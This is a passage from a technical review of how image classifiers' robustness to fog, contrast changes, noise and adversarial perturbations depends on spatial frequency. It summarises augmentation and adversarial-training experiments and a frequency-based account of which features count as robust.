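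Shao and colleagues tested whether a frequency band is necessary by scrambling it in the training images and leaving the rest intact. Scrambling the human band reduced robustness, and scrambling the waves below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. The coarsest waves therefore contribute to robustness in a way that the other frequencies did not replace, at least in networks without adversarial training. None of these experiments produced a classifier of ordinary photographs that is robust without using coarse waves.

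## Training for robustness across the whole spectrum

In the one direct test, training on low-frequency noise made the model much less robust to fog, even though training on Gaussian noise makes a model more robust to noise.

### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes CIFAR-10 images at each frequency, on average, and built "fog noise" with the same spectrum:

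$$\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}\,U_{i,j}, \qquad r_{i,j}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2).$$

The patterns U are the single waves of the Fourier heat map, and each σ matches the typical strength of fog at that frequency. They then trained a network on images with this noise and tested it on the fog images of CIFAR-10-C. These are the percentage accuracies at the five severities:

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
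|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

The heat map shows that the training made the network less sensitive to low-frequency waves. Yet accuracy under fog fell by 5 points at the lowest severity and by 28 at the highest. A general loss of accuracy could explain the 5-point drop but not the 28-point one.

The linear account predicts the opposite. In the two-feature example, training with noise of standard deviation 2 on the coarse feature alone cuts its weight from 2 to 0.4 and leaves the fine weight at 30. Accuracy after a coarse shift of 4 rises from 91.7% to 99.7%, with almost no loss on clean inputs. The example therefore omits something that matters for real fog.

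Yin and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Their filtering experiments support this. On CIFAR-10, a low-pass filter that removes 799 fine frequencies lowers clean accuracy by 3.9 points, while a high-pass filter that removes only 63 frequencies, including the coarsest, lowers it by 2.5 points. The high-pass filter's effect is about eight times as large per frequency removed. In the two-feature example, by contrast, the fine feature is almost enough on its own.

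The asymmetry explains why ignoring coarse waves hurts performance, but not why the network handles fog so much worse than a network with no special training. The rest of the explanation is probably that an average spectrum leaves out some of fog's effects. Fog brightens a picture and fades whatever lies behind it. Fog noise is independent of the picture and has a mean of zero, so it darkens the picture as often as it brightens it.

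Two changes with the same spectrum can have very different effects. Halving the contrast of a striped pattern leaves the stripes in place at half their strength. Adding a second set of stripes, half as strong and randomly positioned, produces stripes with anything from half to one and a half times the original strength, and can move them by up to a twelfth of a cycle. Fading also shrinks all the waves of a picture by the same factor, which preserves their relative strengths, whereas independent noise changes them randomly. A network trained on fog noise learns to rely less on coarse waves, so it has little else to use when real fog fades the fine detail.

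Training on a low-frequency change that keeps the picture's structure works better. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) started from a network trained with AugMix, which blends each training image with randomly transformed copies of itself. They trained it further on images with altered contrast, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy improved under fog, frost and brightness changes, and the error on clean images stayed at 11.8%. The network also got better at some kinds of noise but worse at blur. Fog lowers contrast, so the training partly overlaps with the test, but the result does show that a network can learn to tolerate a low-frequency change without losing clean accuracy.

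### More varied training images

Yin and colleagues' remedy was to train on a wider range of image changes. They used AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations tuned for accuracy on clean images, and removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark includes them. They also tried "all-but-one" training, which uses all the available corruptions except one, at a given severity, and tests on the one left out. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10-C. The clean accuracy for all-but-one training is an average over several networks.

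| Test images | Natural | All-but-one | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 95.5 | 96.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 90.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 90.2 | 95.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 93.4 | 78.3 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8 | 85.0 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 93.7 | 70.7 |

AutoAugment raised average accuracy over the fifteen corruptions from 77% to 86% and lowered the mCE from 100 to 64. It reduced accuracy only under pixelation. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 57.2% to 65.3% under fog, from 44.5% to 56.6% under reduced contrast, and by one point on clean images. Gaussian augmentation was still far more accurate under noise, reaching 92.3% under shot noise on CIFAR-10.

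Training on all the corruptions but one helped greatly with noise, where the training set still contained similar corruptions, but it gained less than a point under fog. AutoAugment gained more than four points without using any of the benchmark's corruptions directly. The choice of changes in training therefore matters more than the number of different changes.

The contrast result is not a clean test of transfer to an unfamiliar change, because AugMix's operations include equalization, which changes an image's contrast by spreading its pixel values over the full range. AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, and Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* that some of AutoAugment's remaining operations could still be correlated with the corruptions.

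Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, provide a partial check by training networks with different subsets of AugMix's operations. The average error on CIFAR-10-C was 27.0% with flips and crops alone. Adding rotations, shears and shifts reduced it to 15.2%, and then adding the operations on pixel values reduced it to 10.9%. More than two thirds of the average gain therefore came from operations that don't alter contrast, although these averages don't show how much of the gain under fog came from them.

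Soklaski and colleagues then added single Fourier waves to the mixture. They drew the spatial frequency uniformly, because choosing waves at random would favour high-frequency waves, which are more numerous. The training waves had norms of up to 2 in each colour channel. The next table gives error rates on CIFAR-10. For the last column, an attacker picks the single most damaging wave of norm 2 and adds it to every test image.

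| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Average wave | Worst wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 5.7 | 27.0 | 46 | 88 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 10.9 | 28 | 83 |
| AugMix with waves | 5.2 | 9.9 | 9 | 15 |

Training on waves from the whole spectrum made the network robust to single waves at every frequency, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It also helped against larger waves of norm 4, where the worst wave caused an error rate of 44%, compared with 90% for AugMix alone.

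At the highest severity of CIFAR-100-C, the added waves improved accuracy by more than ten points under several kinds of noise and digital corruption, but they reduced AugMix's gain under contrast changes and impulse noise. This is a milder version of the fog-noise result, since the network became less sensitive to waves at all frequencies and still did worse under a change made up mostly of coarse waves. Soklaski and colleagues ask whether robustness to waves in one part of the spectrum reliably predicts robustness to the corruptions concentrated there, and for contrast changes it seems not to.

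### Keeping fine detail useful

In the two-feature example, noise training makes a model vulnerable to coarse changes because it removes the fine evidence that used to outweigh them. A method that makes a network robust to noise while preserving its use of fine detail should avoid much of the trade-off. Lopes and colleagues attempt this with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to only a random square of each training image. On CIFAR-10, the square is 25 pixels wide, so it covers at most 61% of the image, but the noise can be ten times as strong as in ordinary Gaussian augmentation.

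On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 96.2% for the natural network, 94.1% for the network trained with noise over the whole image and 96.6% for the one trained with noise in patches. To check that the gains were not limited to noise, Lopes and colleagues calculated the mCE without the noise corruptions. This mCE was 99.5 with full-image noise and 85.8 with patches, relative to 100 for the natural network.

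They report that for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with corruptions applied in memory, full-image noise increased the number of errors by 7% under fog and 5% under reduced contrast, while patches lowered it by 2% and 4%. Clean accuracy was 76.4% for the natural network, 75.6% with full-image noise and 76.0% with patches. With patches, the larger ResNet-200 made 4% fewer errors under fog and 5% fewer under reduced contrast, and lost no clean accuracy. Patches therefore remove the penalty at low frequencies, but the gain there is small compared with AutoAugment's. Adding patches to AutoAugment raised clean accuracy from 77.0% to 77.3% and lowered the mCE from 85.5 to 77.9.

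In heat maps, the first layer of a network trained with patches still responded to high-frequency waves, but these waves caused relatively few errors at the output. On high-pass filtered images, the network was about as accurate as a naturally trained one, whereas a network trained with strong noise over the whole image did badly. These results suggest that patches reduced the network's sensitivity to high-frequency waves while preserving its reliance on them. A linear model cannot do this, but a deep network can, perhaps by learning which parts of an image are noisy and using the fine detail elsewhere.

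Saikia and colleagues instead divide the work between two networks and average their predictions. The low-frequency expert is the AugMix network with extra contrast training. For the high-frequency expert, they trained an AugMix network with a penalty on rapid changes within the first layer's feature maps, then trained it further on noisy and blurred images. The penalty is proportional to the total variation of each feature map, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values. Despite its name, the high-frequency expert relies less on fine waves, and "high-frequency" refers to the corruptions it withstands. These are the percentage errors on the 100-class subset of ImageNet:

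| Model | Clean | Average over corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix network | 11.8 | 40.9 |
| Low-frequency expert | 11.8 | 39.1 |
| High-frequency expert | 16.0 | 31.5 |
| Two AugMix networks | 10.9 | 39.1 |
| Two networks, each trained on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| The two experts together | 11.7 | 25.9 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, since both pairs trained on similar changes. Dividing the changes between the networks lowered the corruption error by 3.1 points and raised the clean error by 0.7. On the full ImageNet dataset, with stronger augmentation, the experts had a clean error of 22.7% and an mCE of 47.9, compared with 23.9% and 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50.

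Training included noise, blur and contrast changes, which the benchmark also tests, so the average overstates how well the method would handle unfamiliar corruptions. Saikia and colleagues therefore also tested it on photographs of road traffic in real bad weather. In fog, the classification error was 26.3% with standard augmentation, 19.0% for two networks trained with the same strong augmentation and 17.7% for the two experts. The set has only 1,000 photographs across four kinds of weather, so the 1.3-point difference between the two pairs may be partly chance. The experts were no better than the identical pair at locating objects in fog.

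### Changing adversarial training itself

Researchers have also tried to improve adversarial training by changing how a network processes frequencies, but they disagree about the direction. Bu, Huang and Cui, in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, strengthen the preference for low frequencies. After each stage of the network, their module applies a low-pass filter to the feature maps and recombines the two parts:

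$$\alpha\,\hat{x} + (1-\alpha)(x-\hat{x}).$$

Here x is a feature map and x̂ is its low-frequency part. At α = 0.5 the low and high frequencies have equal weight, and at α = 1 only the low frequencies remain. The network learns a value of α between 0.5 and 1 for each channel. In one trained network, α averaged 0.69 in the first stage and 0.77 in the third.

*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) treats the same preference as a defect because it wastes useful information in the fine detail. The paper's module splits the features after the first layer into high-frequency and low-frequency parts, passes the high-frequency part through a small extra network meant to recover useful patterns, and adds the two parts back together. An additional penalty keeps the network from giving the high-frequency part too little weight.

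Both groups measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after adding each module to standard adversarial training.

| Module | Network and data | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours low frequencies | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.1 → 82.9 | 47.4 → 49.3 |
| Favours low frequencies | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.3 → 86.0 | 51.4 → 51.9 |
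| Favours low frequencies | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 57.8 → 58.8 | 22.4 → 25.2 |
| Restores high frequencies | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.2 → 85.9 | 51.7 → 53.8 |
| Restores high frequencies | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 60.9 → 61.9 | 27.9 → 30.3 |

Opposite changes in frequency preference brought gains of similar size, so the direction of the preference is very unlikely to be the main cause. An experiment by Bu and colleagues supports this. They fixed α at different values in a ResNet-18 and measured accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point between the extremes, from 53.2% at α = 0.1, which strongly favours high frequencies, through 53.9% at 0.5 to 54.2% at 1.

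Zhang and colleagues also report that a network using only the high-frequency part of its features still had 46.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.1% for the unmodified network. This is weaker evidence for high frequencies than it seems, because their method obtains the "high-frequency part" by multiplying the original feature map by a separate weight at each position. The result can still contain plenty of low-frequency information.

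Neither group tested fog or reduced contrast. Bu and colleagues added random noise in different frequency ranges to the images, and found that neither standard adversarial training nor their module made a network much more robust to very low-frequency noise. A stronger preference for low frequencies would probably not make a network more robust to fog. Restoring its use of fine detail seems more promising, but this would need to be tested on fog.

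### Adversarial training with diffusion models

The largest recent gains come from adding diffusion-generated images to the training set. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses the diffusion model's internal features, which depend less on high frequencies than a standard classifier's features do. It adds a term to the adversarial loss that encourages the classifier's features for an adversarial image to resemble the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy version of the original.

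On CIFAR-10, this term improved both accuracies, with and without the generated images:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, no generated images | 84.6 | 55.3 |
| The same with diffusion features | 89.2 | 57.7 |
| Vision transformer, 50 million generated images | 94.4 | 71.3 |
| The same with diffusion features | 95.1 | 72.0 |

On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and generated images, the diffusion features raised a convolutional network's clean accuracy from 74.4% to 76.3% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.3% to 56.4%.

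In one setting, training the classifier to imitate diffusion features raised AutoAttack accuracy to 64.1%, from 63.4% with no target features. Imitating features from a classifier trained on noisy images lowered it to 62.6%, so the benefit did not come simply from using features trained on noisy images. Diffusion features also made the gradient of the loss smaller overall, and most of all at low frequencies, where sensitivity was highest. The noisy-image classifier's features increased sensitivity at middle and high frequencies.

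Lower sensitivity to coarse waves isn't enough to show that a model will handle fog, because the fog-noise network had it too. The paper tests only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, so we don't know how these classifiers handle fog and reduced contrast. We can't infer this from their high clean accuracy, since Kireev and colleagues' networks could lose a lot of accuracy under fog while losing very little on clean images.

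### Resisting attacks and fog together

None of these experiments shows a single model with both strong ℓ∞ robustness and good accuracy under fog and low contrast. The studies of AutoAugment, Patch Gaussian, paired experts and Fourier waves include no gradient-based ℓ∞ attacks on their models, and the studies that modify adversarial training include no fog or contrast tests.

The augmented models would probably do badly under attack. In Soklaski and colleagues' tests, adding the same wave, the worst one of norm 1, to every image gave an AugMix network an error rate of 38%. That wave changes pixel values by about 11/255, only slightly more than the usual limit. Training on waves reduced the error to 8%, but an ℓ∞ attacker can combine many waves and position them separately for each image.

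It is less clear whether adversarially trained models must do badly in fog. To resist every change of up to 8/255, a network has to stop using some of the fine detail that would help it in fog. But Saikia and colleagues' contrast training shows that a network can learn to tolerate fading directly without losing clean accuracy, and the frequency account doesn't rule out an adversarially trained network learning the same thing. A direct test would add contrast changes to a modern adversarial training method, leave fog out of the training, and report the same network's accuracy under AutoAttack, fog and reduced contrast.

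## Robust features defined relative to a perturbation spectrum

A feature is robust only relative to a particular set of input changes, so a network can resist ℓ∞ attacks and still fail in fog. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb that low-frequency features are robust and high-frequency ones are not. This rule fits the experiments with small pixel changes but fails for other kinds of change.

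### The formal definition

Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. They shift and scale each feature's value f(x) for an image x to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the data. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

and γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

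Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to the image x, and "inf" is the lowest value that any of them can produce. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

The definition does not specify Δ. It could contain every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value, or fog of every density. Since Δ may differ from image to image, it can also contain changes that depend on the image, such as reducing its contrast.

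The choice of Δ also affects which features an experiment treats as robust. To build a training set that contained mainly robust features, Ilyas and colleagues started from an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same values in the network's last hidden layer. Natural training on the adjusted images gave a new network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. But "robust" here means "used by the original network", and the features that network used depended on the perturbations it was trained against, so a different Δ could have given a training set with different features.

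### A limit for each frequency

To restate the test by frequency, let the feature be the strength of a single wave k, with an average of +m(k) in one class and −m(k) in the other. Suppose the attacker may change this strength by at most e(k). The worst change moves it by e(k) towards the wrong class, so the average in the second test becomes

$$m(k) - e(k).$$

Scaling the feature to variance 1 changes the size of this number but not its sign. The feature is therefore robust if m(k) is larger than e(k) and non-robust if m(k) is smaller.

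The coarse and fine features from the two-feature classifier, with averages of ±2 and ±0.3, show how much a feature's robustness depends on e(k). The table gives the value of each test after scaling.

| Limit | Coarse feature | Fine feature |
|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Flat: 0.5 for both | 0.67 | −0.63 |
| Fog-like: 3 for coarse, 0.1 for fine | −0.45 | 0.63 |

Only the coarse feature is robust under the flat limit, and only the fine one is robust under the fog-like limit, although the images and classes are the same in both cases.

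The flat limit has the same shape as the spectrum of white noise. The fog-like limit puts most of the change into coarse waves, as fog does in the spectra that Yin and colleagues measured. Noise and weather do less damage than an attacker, who chooses the worst change, but the features keep the same order of robustness. With random noise of standard deviation 0.5 on both features, the coarse one alone predicts the class correctly 96% of the time and the fine one 72%. With a standard deviation of 3 on the coarse feature and 0.1 on the fine one, the figures are 74% and 98%.

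With many frequencies, which features are robust depends on whether the class averages or the perturbation limits fall faster as frequency rises. Suppose the class average at k cycles is m(k) = 4/k. A flat limit of 0.5 leaves the features below 8 cycles robust, while a limit of 16/k², which falls faster than the averages, leaves those above 4 cycles robust. The rule of thumb holds only for perturbations whose spectrum falls more slowly than the useful signal in the images.

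*TaFD* (2026) finds that on CIFAR-100, attacks with a limit on pixel changes concentrate their energy at higher frequencies, while an attack that alters colours produces smooth shifts across the whole image.

A classifier's whole score is also a feature, so the same test applies to it. The natural two-feature classifier has an average score of 13, which an attacker can reduce by 16 points under the flat limit and 9 under the fog-like limit. The noise-trained classifier has an average score of 3.55, which an attacker can reduce by 1.4 points under the flat limit and 4.9 under the fog-like limit. The natural score is therefore robust only under the fog-like limit, and the noise-trained score only under the flat limit.

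Ilyas and colleagues also prove how training responds to Δ in a simple case. They take two normally distributed classes and an attacker with an ℓ2 limit, and describe vulnerability as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance, the attacker's and the one that the data imply. Robust training mixes the two. For small enough limits, it replaces the true variance S in each direction with a larger one. If the attacker measures changes to wave k in units of e(k), rescaling the waves turns their formula into

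$$\frac{S_k}{2}+\frac{e(k)^2}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{S_k\,e(k)^2}{\lambda}+\frac{S_k^2}{4}},$$

where λ falls as the attacker's overall budget grows. The weight on each wave is its class average divided by this variance. With λ = 2.5 for illustration, the natural weights of 2 and 30 become 1.7 and 2.2 under the flat limit, and 0.33 and 17.6 under the fog-like one. In this model, robust training reduces reliance on whichever waves the attacker can change most relative to their natural variation.

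### Attacks with a chosen spectrum

Faghri and colleagues' Fourier-ℓ∞ attack sets e(k) directly by capping the size of each Fourier coefficient of the perturbation, whereas a pixel limit determines e(k) only indirectly. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss and takes its Fourier transform. It then gives every coefficient the largest permitted size, keeps its phase, transforms the result back into pixels and adds it to the image. The cap can be a single number or a table with one entry per frequency, so the attacker can choose any perturbation spectrum.

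High-frequency attacks succeeded with smaller changes than low-frequency ones. In an example with a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, the high-frequency attack succeeded with a cap of 8/255, while the low-frequency attack needed 50/255. So the coarse features that this network used survived a cap of 8/255 at all frequencies, but not a cap about six times higher at low frequencies. The ratio may partly reflect the width of the bands, because an attacker has fewer ways to change the image in a band with fewer frequencies.

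Faghri and colleagues also tested leading CIFAR-10 defences against perturbations with the same cap at every frequency. They looked for the largest cap at which accuracy stayed within one percentage point of clean accuracy. By this measure, networks trained to handle corruptions, without adversarial training, did about as well as networks trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks. At a cap of 20/255, every network had almost zero accuracy.

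Robustness to a limit on pixels may carry over poorly to a limit on Fourier coefficients because the two limits allow very different changes, even though both are flat across frequencies. Under Faghri and colleagues' scaling of the Fourier transform, which preserves the ℓ2 norm, a limit of 8/255 on either pixels or coefficients allows a total ℓ2 norm of about 1.0 in one 32 by 32 colour channel. For example, one feature could be the brightness of a single pixel, with class averages 0.2 above and below grey, and another could be the strength of a single wave of unit ℓ2 norm, with class averages of ±0.3.

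| Feature | Class average | Largest change, pixel limit | Largest change, Fourier limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.2 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| One wave | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.04 |

The pixel is robust only under the pixel limit, and the wave only under the Fourier limit. An attacker with a Fourier limit can add only a little of each wave, but can line up the crests of all the waves at one pixel and so change that pixel a lot. A flat spectrum therefore doesn't determine which features are robust, because robustness also depends on how the attacker may combine the waves.

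Training can target a chosen spectrum too. Maiya and colleagues adversarially trained 64 networks per dataset, each against perturbations at a single frequency, and attacked every network at every frequency. Each network did well against attacks at its training frequency, even when that frequency was low. Those trained on middle or high frequencies also withstood attacks over a fairly broad range. Maiya and colleagues present the low-frequency result as contradicting Yin and colleagues, but Yin and colleagues' fog-noise network also became less sensitive to low-frequency perturbations, although it failed to handle fog itself.

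### The same limit on different datasets

The averages m(k) come from the data, so a feature's label can change with the dataset even if the limit stays the same. To estimate which frequencies matter, Maiya and colleagues deleted some of them at random during training, then tested the models on ordinary images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest quarter had little effect except on CIFAR-10.

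Maiya and colleagues then varied how much of the training perturbation went to low frequencies. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a larger low-frequency share made networks more robust to standard attacks but less accurate on clean images. However, robustness on ImageNet fell steeply when 90% of the weight went to the lower half of the spectrum, which they attribute to neglect of the middle frequencies. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply as the low-frequency share grew, because those networks also needed protection at high frequencies.

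The same dependence on the data appeared in two other results. A preference for low frequencies protected networks on house-number images but not on CIFAR-10, and reversing the order of frequencies in the images reversed the margins.

Some models have no safe frequency band at the usual pixel limit of 8/255. *Same Answer, Different Representations* reports that, at this limit, low-frequency attacks on models that answer questions about images succeeded 79% of the time and high-frequency attacks 82%. But these rates depend on which features the models have learned to use. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, whether a feature is robust depends only on the data and Δ, so a band could still contain robust features that a model ignores.

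### What a spectrum leaves out

A spectrum does not record phase, the position of each wave's crests. A white dot on a black background has the same spectrum wherever it is, so a classifier needs phase to tell whether the dot is on the left or the right.

Phase also carries much of the information in photographs. *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023) describes a ResNet-50 trained on images that kept their original phases but had the same amplitude for every wave. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was only 6.8% lower. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) finds that networks can learn from either phase or amplitude but rely more on amplitude when they have both. People, by contrast, recognize objects mainly from phase, according to *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (2022). Two networks could therefore use the same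 frequencies but extract different information from them.

The effect of fine detail can also depend on the coarse picture around it. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,140 ImageNet photographs that a naturally trained ResNet-50 got wrong and an adversarially trained one got right. Removing the high frequencies corrected the natural network on 31.8% of them, so fine detail had contributed to those errors. They then combined this detail with the low frequencies of other photographs. The natural network gave the hybrid the original wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

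They conclude that the detail misleads only when it lines up with particular coarse structures. The transplant is not a clean test of this, because they chose recipient photographs that both networks classified correctly, and these may contain enough coarse evidence to outweigh any misleading detail. Their cropping result also supports the conclusion. Cropping 2% from the edges hardly changes a spectrum, but it removed 738 photographs from the group and added 873 others. Some of that turnover would happen with any small change, because many errors are by a narrow margin.

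Many features that people would name span a wide range of frequencies. A sharp edge, for example, is a sum of low- and high-frequency waves whose phases align at the edge. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small, predictive parts of robust ones, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. Dividing an image by frequency would separate a whisker from the cat's outline and split the outline itself across several bands.

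Finally, e(k) describes changes that an attacker adds to each wave separately, but reducing contrast multiplies all the waves by the same factor. Suppose the coarse waves in a picture contribute 4 points to the right class and the fine waves contribute 2 points to the wrong one. Fading the picture to 15% contrast reduces these contributions to 0.6 and 0.3, so the right class still wins if the classifier has no fixed offset. An attacker who can change each contribution separately by up to the same 85% could weaken the coarse waves and strengthen the fine ones, leaving 0.6 points for the right class and 3.7 for the wrong one.

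### Features that people use

One could object that this definition makes robustness too relative. People recognize objects in noise, fog and poor light, so the features they use may be robust whatever perturbation limit a researcher chooses. On this view, low-frequency features would count as robust because people can see them.

People depend mostly on a middle band of frequencies, and training networks to prefer that band made them easier to attack. A network can also use the same frequencies as people without using the same information. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* tested this with human brain scans, comparing which pictures produced similar or different responses in each network and in each of three brain areas. Networks trained to prefer low frequencies, the human band or both mostly matched the brain no better than an ordinary network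 did. The strongest blur-based preference modestly improved the match in two of the three areas, but the gains were far below those of networks trained directly on brain data.

A better version of the objection drops frequency and defines Δ as the set of all changes that leave a person's answer the same. This is a reasonable standard for many uses, since people supply the labels. Ilyas and colleagues also describe non-robust features as non-robust under a "human-selected notion of similarity". A person's overall judgement is robust to these changes by definition, but the separate features behind it need not be. For example, someone may recognize a car by its outline when blur has removed the badge, and by the badge when another vehicle hides most of the outline.
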